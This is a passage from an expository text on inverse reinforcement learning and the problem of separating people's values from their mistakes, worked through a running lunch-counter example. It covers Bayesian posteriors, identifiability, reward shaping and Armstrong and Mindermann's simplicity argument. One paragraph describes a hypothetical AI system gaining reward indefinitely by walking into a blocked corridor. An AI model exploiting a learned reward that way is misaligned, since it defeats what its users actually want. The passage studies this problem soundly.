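where ε is a limit that the observer sets. A reward function has to meet this condition for every traveller. The majority therefore cannot outvote the one person who uses a portal, since any reward function that makes her route look too bad is excluded. With 20 travellers this method scored 0.043 when each knew one portal, and 0.002 when they knew progressively more.

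Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. The solutions required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The maximum-entropy method ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one only 32 per cent of the time on average, below the 50 per cent it would get by treating all solutions alike. Their method ranked the correct solution higher 70 per cent of the time.

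They also prove that, for some sets of demonstrations, the error of their method can be arbitrarily small while the error of the maximum-entropy method stays above a fixed level.

However, the observer has to know a suitable ε. For the lunches, suppose the better option is worth 1 and the other 0. If crisps are better, the woman loses 0.3 per lunch on average, and if salad is better, she loses 0.7. An ε of 0.5 rules out salad as the better option, 0.8 allows either, and 0.2 rules out both. So the observer can conclude from this method that she prefers crisps only if they already believe that she isn't making a large mistake.

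Even a correct ε usually leaves many possible reward functions, including one that gives everything the same reward, so that no choice is a mistake. To choose among them, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues look for the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This works for portals and arithmetic, where it is clear what counts as doing badly. It is less clear what the baseline should be when someone is choosing lunch, and even less clear when she is choosing a career.

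### People who are still learning what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who watches films of many genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. If an observer treats all her choices alike, the early ones will make her preferences look weaker than they are.

One of their models assumes only that her average regret per film approaches zero. Her *regret* is the total reward she has lost by not choosing the best genre every time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by always guessing that the last genre she chose is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her own.

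But the observer may never learn anything else about her preferences. Suppose she watches a thriller every night from the beginning. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Her choices are identical and her regret is zero in both cases, so any inference method must be persistently wrong in at least one of them. This matters if the thrillers run out and the system has to recommend something else.

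The other model assumes that she becomes noisily rational. She gradually learns how much she likes each genre, but still sometimes chooses the less enjoyable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple method works here. The observer takes the logarithm of each genre's share of her choices, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and divides by α. For the lunches, with α = 1, this gives crisps a utility of 0.42 and salad −0.42.

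The early experiments matter less and less as choices accumulate. For instance, if her total error about her own tastes grows like the square root of the number of films, her average error is about 0.1 after 100 films and 0.01 after 10,000. The observer must know α, and the person choosing must try every genre at least once.

A viewer's choices may reveal only her favourite genre once she stops making mistakes, but they reveal how much she likes all the others if she keeps making them. This depends on her mistakes following the noisy rationality model exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the assumption is unrealistic, since she would eventually have to know the value of every option perfectly and still not always choose the best.

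### Has better prediction helped?

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well, but worried that this would not be enough to infer their values. So far, better prediction alone has done little to separate people's values from their mistakes.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic error model on records of 52 participants crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future, while the new model assumes that they look only a limited distance ahead and that how far depends on the situation. It trains several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or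 10 for the road crossing. A separate network then learns how to mix these policies in each situation.

On episodes not used in training, the model's most likely action matched the participant's 64.7 per cent of the time on the road-crossing task and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for the standard method. A network that copied the participants without inferring any rewards did better than both, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also matched 79.4 per cent of the time, and it too had no representation of what people wanted.

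The more realistic error model also had little effect on the inferred rewards. On average, its rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's on the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. When the researchers trained the same method twice, the two sets of rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 on the road-crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task. Switching to the new error model therefore changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining the old one. Most of the improvement in prediction came from a better description of how people plan.

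There are some signs that the new error model distinguishes what people want from what they do. Kim, Jeong and colleagues divided the traffic situations in the road-crossing task into ten types. The inferred rewards favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six. That seems plausible, since the game gave points for crossing quickly. But the standard method's rewards also favoured walking in all ten, so this result doesn't show that the new model is better at inferring what people want.

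The researchers also tested whether the inferred foresight was related to personality. More anxious participants varied their foresight less in the road-crossing task (p = 0.033), but this relationship weakened and was no longer significant after controlling for their game scores (p = 0.108). More impulsive participants seemed to change their foresight more when a car was close, looking further ahead on the highway and less far ahead when crossing the road, but the road-crossing result was not significant. Repeated training runs also gave inconsistent estimates of how much each driver's foresight changed, so it is not yet clear that the model measures a stable feature of how people plan.

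A better test would be to change people's foresight deliberately, for example by putting them under time pressure, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest. If the inferred foresight became shorter while the inferred rewards stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the model had separated the two. That conclusion would still assume that time pressure changes how people plan but not what they want.

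## What a prior adds and where the posterior can end

An observer who can't settle on one error model can put a prior over several and use the woman's choices to compare them. Each hypothesis then pairs something she might want with a way she might go wrong. As the observer sees more lunches, the posterior may concentrate on the right pair, concentrate on a wrong one, or stay divided forever between pairs that make the same predictions.

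### Bayes' rule at the lunch counter

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two hypotheses H and K, this means that

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | H) / P(data | K).

Suppose the observer starts with three hypotheses about the woman at the lunch counter, and then she takes crisps 70 times and salad 30 times.

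| Hypothesis | Chance of crisps at each lunch | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes crisps, slips 30% of the time | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Likes salad, slips 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.50 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Likes salad, gives in to crisps 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If she slips 30 per cent of the time whichever dish she likes, each choice of crisps multiplies the odds that she likes crisps by 7/3, and each choice of salad divides them by 7/3. She chose crisps 40 more times than salad, so the odds grow by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴. Even someone who began with odds of a billion to one in favour of salad would end with odds of about 500,000 to one in favour of crisps.

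But the temptation hypothesis, that she likes salad but gives in to crisps 70 per cent of the time, assigns every lunch exactly the same probability as the hypothesis that she likes crisps and slips 30 per cent of the time. The odds between these two therefore stay at the prior value of 9 to 1 in favour of crisps, however many lunches are observed. The probability that she likes salad has fallen from 0.55 to 0.10 only because the lunches have ruled out one explanation of how a salad lover might behave.

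If the observer had never thought of temptation and had started with equal odds on the other two hypotheses, the posterior probability of the salad hypothesis would be about two in a quadrillion. The lunches are the same and the arithmetic is correct, so the extra confidence comes entirely from leaving out the temptation hypothesis.

The range of error rates in the prior has a similar effect. Suppose the observer thinks that every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, whichever dish she likes. Then the hundred lunches don't change the odds between crisps and salad, because liking crisps with an error rate of 30 per cent predicts the same choices as liking salad with an error rate of 70 per cent, and every other rate can be paired in the same way. If the observer allows only error rates below 50 per cent, the same lunches favour crisps by about 36,000 to 1.

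### When the posterior finds the truth

How fast the odds grow depends on how much the predictions differ. Let P(x) be the true probability of each possible observation x, and Q(x) the probability that a hypothesis gives it. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of Q from P is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero if the hypothesis Q predicts every probability correctly and positive otherwise. Each observation adds D(P ‖ Q), on average, to the log odds of the truth P over Q. If the true chance of crisps is 0.7 and a hypothesis puts it at 0.3, the divergence is 0.7 × log(7/3) + 0.3 × log(3/7), or about 0.34, so the odds against that hypothesis grow by a factor of about 1.4 per lunch.

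With infinitely many hypotheses, wrong ones may be arbitrarily close to the truth, which makes it harder to prove that the posterior converges. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, prove convergence for people who solve an optimisation problem with unknown weights, such as a commuter who minimises a weighted sum of travel time and cost. Doubling both weights changes none of her decisions, so only their ratio can be inferred.

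Watching her choose between the same two options every morning may not reveal the ratio. Suppose the bus takes 40 minutes and costs £2, while a taxi takes 15 minutes and costs £10. If she takes the bus and never errs, a minute is worth less than 32p to her, and watching a thousand identical mornings adds nothing. If she takes the taxi on a day when it costs £7, a minute is worth more than 20p. By varying the fares further, the observer can make the range as narrow as they like.

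Chan and colleagues allow for noise, either in the decision itself or in the weights that the person uses on a given day. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true weights if

- for any wrong weights, some situations that the observer has a positive chance of seeing have a different best decision under those weights than under the true ones
- different best decisions lead to different probabilities for what the observer sees
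- in almost every situation, a small change to the true weights changes the best decision and the resulting predictions only slightly (with a technical limit on how large the divergence can get)
- the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, however small.

The first two conditions make the true weights identifiable, meaning that any wrong weights have a positive divergence from the truth, averaged over situations. The last condition restricts the prior only weakly, since a uniform prior over all the weights meets it. A prior that assigns probability 1 to the commuter caring only about money does not meet it, and observing more taxi rides cannot correct that prior.

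In simulations, Chan and colleagues computed *credible regions*, which contain a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. The regions shrank as decisions accumulated and contained the true weights about as often as they should. But the simulated decisions followed the assumed noise model, as the theorem also requires.

### When the truth is missing

Even if none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior may put nearly all its probability on some of them. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under some technical conditions, it concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data. Those hypotheses give the best predictions by this measure, but they may be wrong about what the person wants.

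Suppose the woman likes crisps and slips 30 per cent of the time. The observer believes that crisps lovers hardly ever pass up crisps, and considers only two hypotheses: she likes crisps and slips 5 per cent of the time, or she likes salad and slips 40 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.32 for the crisps hypothesis and 0.18 for the salad hypothesis, so the posterior concentrates on salad. If the prior odds are equal, then after 70 packets of crisps and 30 salads the odds are 1.2 million to 1 that she likes salad. The 30 salads outweigh the 70 packets because each salad is 12 times as probable under the salad hypothesis, while each packet of crisps is only about 2.4 times as probable under the crisps hypothesis.

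This observer could notice that something is wrong, because the winning hypothesis predicts crisps at 40 per cent of lunches and she takes them at 70 per cent. If the temptation hypothesis is true but the observer left it out, there is no such warning. The hypothesis that she likes crisps and slips 30 per cent of the time then predicts her lunches with a divergence of zero, even though it is wrong about what she wants. Checking an error model against behaviour can therefore catch only some mistakes.

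The posterior may not settle at all if two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the woman is indifferent and takes each dish half the time, but the observer considers only that she likes crisps or that she likes salad, with 30 per cent slips in either case. The odds are 7/3 to the power of the lead, which is how many more times she has chosen one dish than the other. After a hundred lunches there is a 76 per cent chance that the odds are at least 29 to 1 for one of the dishes. The lead repeatedly switches from one dish to the other, and tends to grow larger between switches. The observer therefore becomes almost certain that she likes crisps, then almost certain that she likes salad, and never learns that she is indifferent.

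A researcher can easily exclude a hypothesis without noticing. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a very general approach, with a prior over reward functions and, for each one, a prior over the policies that someone with those rewards might follow. The posterior for a reward function takes all of its possible policies into account, and in principle these could include giving in to temptation. The paper's experiments, however, assume noisy rationality with an unknown α, which measures how reliably someone chooses better options. The prior for α is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, so the observer can learn how noisy a person's choices are, but not that she usually chooses the worse option.

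The method worked well where this assumption was true. The paper tested it on randomly generated mazes and other decision problems, with simulated demonstrators who were noisily rational. Policies computed from the inferred rewards did significantly better than the demonstrators, measured by the demonstrators' own rewards.

### Hypotheses that no choice can separate

Two observers may give opposite prior odds on temptation versus slips, 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Once her lunches have ruled out the hypothesis that she prefers salad and slips 30 per cent of the time, both observers will predict crisps at 70 per cent of future lunches, so they could never settle their disagreement by betting on what she will take. But if they had to order for her, one would choose crisps and the other salad.

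A change at the counter might help. Suppose the kitchen turns the fryer off for a month, and she takes salad at 80 per cent of lunches. We would expect this if the smell had been tempting her, and not if she liked crisps and slipped at random. But perhaps she likes crisps only when they are freshly fried, and takes salad when they aren't. That hypothesis and the temptation hypothesis can predict the same choices whether the fryer is on or off, so the experiment eliminates the random-slip explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

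Such ties also arise in standard models. The previous section explained noisy rationality in two ways, by hidden reasons that the person can see and the observer cannot, and by a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two explanations are equivalent for whole sequences of behaviour if the rewards from the hidden reasons average zero and have the right spread. In both models, the expected return of each action satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, and the chance of each action depends on that solution in the same way. The same reward function therefore produces the same policy in both models, and the same probability for every history of situations and actions.

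So behaviour of this kind can never change the odds between the two explanations, even if the observer sees every situation infinitely often. For separate lunches, random slips can also produce the same record, so the odds between slips and good reasons stay at their prior value too.

### What a known error model leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how a person errs. It is severe if she always chooses perfectly, since equal rewards for every action fit whatever she does. Noisily rational choices are more informative, since the probability of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. If the observer knows α, these probabilities also fix the scale of the rewards, which otherwise remains unknown. Even then, the observer can't rule out that the same constant was added to every reward, since this changes no choices as long as the person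 can't affect how long the sequence lasts.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what else is open. They use the version of noisy rationality with a bonus for unpredictability, and assume that the observer knows the policy π, the discount factor β, the strength of the bonus λ, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v(s) the expected return from s onwards, with the bonus included:

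r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The observer can choose v freely. With 10 states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

These alternatives differ from one another by *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It changes a reward function to

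r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it. Over a whole sequence, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this depends on where the person started and not on anything she did.

For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the lunch counter and 0 everywhere else. Walking from her desk to the counter adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Whatever she does next takes her away from the counter and subtracts 10, which is worth 9 when discounted back to the moment she left her desk, so the two changes cancel. An observer who sees her walk to the counter cannot tell whether she enjoys arriving and dislikes leaving, or doesn't care about either.

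This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the system's patience stay the same. But suppose an AI system has learned that walking towards the counter from the desk is worth an extra 9, and then someone blocks the corridor. The walk now leads back to the desk, so the system collects 9 every time and never incurs the later penalty of 10. It would maximise its reward by walking into the blocked corridor for ever. A reward function that also depends on where each action leads would avoid this, since ending up back at the desk earns no bonus. A change in patience also stops the bonus and the penalty from cancelling out. With β at 0.99, the later penalty of 10 counts as 9.9, and the trip to the counter looks slightly worse than it should.

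The same sensitivity can help an observer who sees behaviour under different conditions. Suppose a colleague has the same rewards as the woman but a discount factor of 0.5. If they both gain 9 by arriving at the counter and lose 10 by leaving, the trip is worth 9 − 5 = 4 to the colleague and nothing to her, so the colleague will make it more often. If they are both indifferent to arriving and leaving, this difference won't appear.

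Cao and colleagues prove that two policies usually determine the reward function up to a constant if they come from the same rewards under different discount factors or in different environments. With 10 states and three actions, comparing the policies gives 30 equations for 20 unknowns, which are each policy's expected returns from each state. The equations must differ enough to determine these unknowns. If the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Earlier work that they cite showed that, for perfectly rational people, choices in well-chosen environments can determine rewards that depend only on the state, up to a constant and a scale factor.

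Behaviour before a deadline can also be enough to identify the rewards, since people look less far ahead as the end approaches. This requires that the rewards stay the same over time, the observer knows the final reward, and the person's possible actions are varied enough. A regular routine can prevent identification. If someone alternates strictly between home and the office, we can add c to every reward at home and subtract c/β from every reward at the office without changing their behaviour, because each gain at home cancels the discounted loss at the office a step later.

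All of this depends on the rewards being the same in both cases. Two people the observer compares must want the same things, and moving one person to a new environment must not change what she wants.

### Convergence to a class of reward functions

If several reward functions make the same predictions, the posterior can at best converge to the whole class of them. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, prove this kind of convergence for a method that learns the error model from examples. The observer has records of people performing training tasks with known reward functions, and wants to infer the reward function in a new task. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward function, the method looks for similar actions in similar situations in the training records, and gives more weight to records whose reward functions resemble the candidate. This technique is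 called *kernel density estimation*.

Two reward functions belong to the same class if each observation has the same probability under both. As records of the new task and of the training tasks both grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the class that contains the true reward function. This requires a prior that gives some probability to reward functions whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of the true one, and training tasks that cover the range of possible reward functions well. Within the class, the prior still determines which reward functions are more probable.

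Mandyam and colleagues' experiments had far fewer training tasks than the theorem needs. In one, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares towards the only square with a reward. The method had training records for three other reward functions. The posterior mean reward was highest in the correct corner, so an agent that followed it would go to the right place, but the mean was wrong for some other squares. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the method had four training tasks. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, it generally lost less value than a method that learned from the new task alone.

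The training tasks could settle whether the woman wants salad, which the tally of her lunches leaves open. If they included many people who were known to want salad and took crisps 70 per cent of the time, the method would treat her lunches as evidence that she wants salad. But someone would first have to find out what those people wanted. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using doctors' written notes about the goals of treatment, which works if the doctors pursued the goals they wrote down.

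### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that a person's preferences can be easier to infer when she is uncertain about the outcome of her choice. In their example, a government must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine him, so the decision reveals nothing about how the government weighs freedom against public health. If he has some symptoms and no test result, the decision does reveal something about how it weighs them.

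Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and no treatment has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treatment is better if q is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients whenever the probability is at least 10 per cent therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

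To estimate c, the observer looks for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. The estimate will be within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases close to the threshold come up. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with a probability of 95 per cent. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

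If every case is clear, q is always 0 or 1, and doctors with different values of c make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then reliably estimate c to within a margin smaller than a quarter, however many decisions the observer sees. In Bayesian terms, the decisions don't change the prior odds between the possible values of c.

An observer can recover c even if the doctor isn't perfect. Suppose she ignores the heart trace but makes the best use of blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recover c from a similar number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which information she ignores, recovery may still be possible under a further condition, but the guarantee requires many more decisions. Knowing only that her decisions are close to the best possible isn't enough, because many values of c are then compatible with what she does, even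 with unlimited data. Limits on how much people lose by their mistakes, like the one in the previous section, therefore don't determine c.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer can calculate the probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. If she misjudges the probabilities, the observer's estimate of her values can be wrong. Suppose she thinks every small risk is twice as large as it is, and treats patients when she believes the probability of a heart attack is at least 20 per cent. Then the true probability at her threshold is 10 per cent. The observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad.

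### Doing whatever she usually does

In online discussions of Christiano's easy goal inference problem, some people have argued that a system that infers rewards might be no better than one that copies people. According to their argument, if the set of possible reward functions is rich enough and the data are unlimited, inverse reinforcement learning will end up reproducing the person's most frequent action in each state.

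This is easy to prove for noisy rationality with a known α. Take any policy π in which every action has some chance, and let

Q(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s).

Now define a reward function by

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β × the expected value of the highest Q in the next state.

With these rewards, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. A noisily rational person with these rewards chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), which equals π(a | s). The reward function therefore fits her behaviour perfectly, and the best action in each state is the one she takes most often. Every other reward function that fits perfectly has the same best actions, so it doesn't matter which of them the prior favours. As long as the environment stays the same, a system that maximises the inferred reward will always take her most frequent action. If she usually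 orders crisps when the queue is long and salad when it is short, the system will always order crisps in a long queue and salad in a short one, whatever the reason for her habits.

A defender of inverse reinforcement learning replied that a system watching people play an Atari game could infer that they want a high score, which it can read from the screen, and then practise until it plays better than they do. An imitator would learn their mistakes as well. The sceptic agreed that this would probably work. But it works because the score is a much more natural candidate than a reward for making whatever move the player would usually make. The second reward predicts the players' moves better, because it also predicts their regular mistakes.

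Enough data would override even a strong prior in favour of the score. Suppose the observer starts with odds of a trillion to one against the reward for typical moves, but that reward makes each actual move, on average, 1 per cent more probable than the score does. The odds are even after about 2,800 moves, and then increasingly favour the reward for typical moves. The defender had argued that the prior hardly matters with a nearly infinite training set. The sceptic took this as support for the objection, since the data would then override whatever structure the observer had hoped to impose.

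The observer could instead exclude such rewards and consider only functions of the score. No hypothesis then fits the players' behaviour exactly, so the set of hypotheses is misspecified, but this lets the observer treat some of their moves as mistakes. The restriction works in a game because we already know roughly what the players want.

The defender's other suggestion was to build in more knowledge of how people think. The system would first learn how the world works, partly from situations where nobody acts, so that it couldn't confuse facts about the world with rewards. It would also keep this world model no larger than the human cortex, so that it would attribute some mistakes to the brain's limits and not to what the person wants. This is an error model again, and the defender accepted that a good one might require reverse-engineering the brain.

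## Why a prior for simplicity does not pick out human values

If two explanations of someone's behaviour make the same predictions, only the prior can decide between them. Ideally, the prior wouldn't depend on anyone's opinions about human nature, and the usual candidate is Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this prior will not pick out what a person wants. They prove that some useless explanations of the person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be, and they conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated.

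### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Like Christiano in his easy goal inference problem, Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the person's whole policy, π. The observer also knows how the world responds to any action the person might take. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the policy is deterministic, so the person always does the same thing in the same situation. The observer only has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

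Suppose the woman at the lunch counter always takes salad when the queue is short and crisps when it is long. This is a complete policy for a world with two states and two actions. A reward function for this world is four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each dish in each kind of queue.

Whatever those four numbers are, some planner turns them into her policy, because a planner can choose salad in a short queue and crisps in a long one regardless of the rewards. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that can't produce her policy from any reward function.

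Watching the person in enough different environments often removes the ambiguities described in the previous section. It doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce what she does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's claim that facts never imply what ought to be the case.

Economists have a similar problem, because a policy also depends on what the person believes about the consequences of her actions. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume these beliefs match the true probabilities. In a game that the player plainly wants to win, economists can take the rewards as known and infer the beliefs instead. In either case, the extra assumption comes from the economist, not from the person's choices.

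### Three useless explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy, which they call *degenerate*. For the lunches, they are as follows.

| How the planner chooses | Short queue: salad | Short queue: crisps | Long queue: salad | Long queue: crisps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her policy, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
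| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first pair, the woman wants nothing and follows her policy anyway. An AI system that tried to maximise her reward would have no reason to order one dish over the other. In the second, she wants only to do whatever she does, so the system would copy her. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option, so the system would do the opposite of what she does, ordering crisps in a short queue and salad in a long one.

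A more sensible explanation is that she would rather have salad at every lunch, but can't resist the smell of the fryer if she has to wait. The reward function gives 1 for salad and 0 for crisps in both kinds of queue. The planner chooses the option with the highest reward in a short queue, and crisps in a long one regardless of the rewards. An AI system that maximised this reward function would always order salad.

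This explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the two changes cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Here, the reversed pair gives −1 for salad and 0 for crisps. On this account she prefers crisps, but she takes the dish she likes less when the queue is short, and takes crisps when it is long, regardless of her preference. An AI system that maximised the reversed reward function would always order crisps.

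Most people would reject all of these except the temptation story. The question is whether a preference for simplicity would reject them too.

### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million 9s in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because usually no description of it is much shorter than the full list of results. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

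Every explanation of the two-state lunch policy fits in a few lines, so the differences in length don't mean much. The argument is about a person's entire policy, which covers every situation she could be in and might take an enormous program to describe.

Complexity also depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their theorem to languages in which a few simple operations have short programs. These include applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into a planner that ignores rewards, turning a policy into a reward function that gives 1 for following it, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward function. The *greedy* planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, must also have a short program. In an ordinary language, it only needs a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

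A language is *c-reasonable* if a program can turn any planner-reward pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, or into the reversed pair, with at most c extra bits.

The proof is then short. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy π, and let m be its complexity. To produce a degenerate pair, a program can

1. generate p and R, which takes m bits
2. apply p to R to get π
3. build the degenerate pair from π.

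In a c-reasonable language, the last two steps add at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most m + c. Its complexity is at least m, because it fits the policy and m is the minimum for pairs that do. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the policy.

The definition gives K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c for the reversed pair. Reversing the signs again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c. The complexity of any pair, including the true one, therefore differs from that of its opposite by at most c bits.

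### What the theorem implies

Suppose c is 10. Each degenerate pair then has at least 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the prior weight of the simplest pair. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. All the pairs that fit her policy predict the same behaviour, so no observation of what she does can change either ratio.

However, 10 bits is very little, not much more than one typed character. A Python function that ignores its input and returns the policy could be written as "lambda R: pi", which is 12 characters, or 96 bits. If c is 100, the theorem guarantees only that a degenerate pair has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the simplest pair. If the sensible pair were the simplest, an observer with this prior could be practically certain of it.

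The theorem only limits how much shorter the sensible pair can be than the degenerate ones, so it doesn't show on its own that a simplicity prior leads to a degenerate explanation. To reach that conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their conjecture that the sensible pair is longer.

The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. "Takes the highest reward" is about as long as "takes the lowest reward", and changing the signs in a list of what someone likes barely changes its length, so there seems to be no general reason why the true pair should be shorter. A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that one can insert a double negation into any theory, and that Occam's razor still works in science. But in science it often doesn't matter which version we pick. Physicists could swap the names of positive and negative charge throughout their theories without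 changing any prediction. Swapping what a person wants with what she wants to avoid also leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged, but an AI system that tries to help her will then do the opposite of what it should.

### How much an AI system could lose

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R, Reg(π, R), is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of π. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AI systems that receive corrupted reward signals. Suppose a system can't rule out any reward function. Then, whatever policy π it follows,

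max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Under some reward function, the system's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, let D be the worst possible regret, and take a reward function under which the best policy beats the worst by D. Reversing that reward function swaps the best and worst policies. If the system's policy falls short of the best by x under the original rewards, it falls short by D − x under the reversed ones. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

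For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, the loss from getting a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A system that always orders salad risks losing 2. A system that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever dish is better, which is half the worst case, and no system can guarantee a lower average loss.

The bound describes what the observer can't rule out, but not how likely a large loss is. It applies equally to a system that copies the person and to one that does nothing. The proof would not apply if the observer could rule out just the reversed reward functions, but the person's behaviour gives no grounds for doing so.

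### Is the sensible explanation longer?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites the result as showing that nobody can deduce the preferences of irrational agents from their behaviour alone. That follows from the one-line theorem that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The stronger claim, that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer, depends on the length of the reasonable pair of planner and reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to have proved that part. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality. Nobody has a formal definition of this, and they think finding one would probably solve the whole problem.

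They argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong anchoring is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could then use the pair to calculate how much a person loses by her choices in every situation. The same calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because under two of them she never loses anything and under the third she loses 1 at every step.

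Much of this detail is already in the policy, which includes what she would pay for chocolate after thinking of any given number. The policy doesn't include the judgement that paying more because of a random number is a mistake, while paying more because the chocolate tastes better is not. The conjecture holds only if such judgements take many bits to describe, even given the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that a planner and reward function that matched human judgements would be complex, because those judgements vary so much. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's lotteries in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. The order of the questions in a survey can also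 affect how people describe their own values. A planner and reward function that matched one person's judgements would therefore contain information about her culture, her personality and how she was asked.

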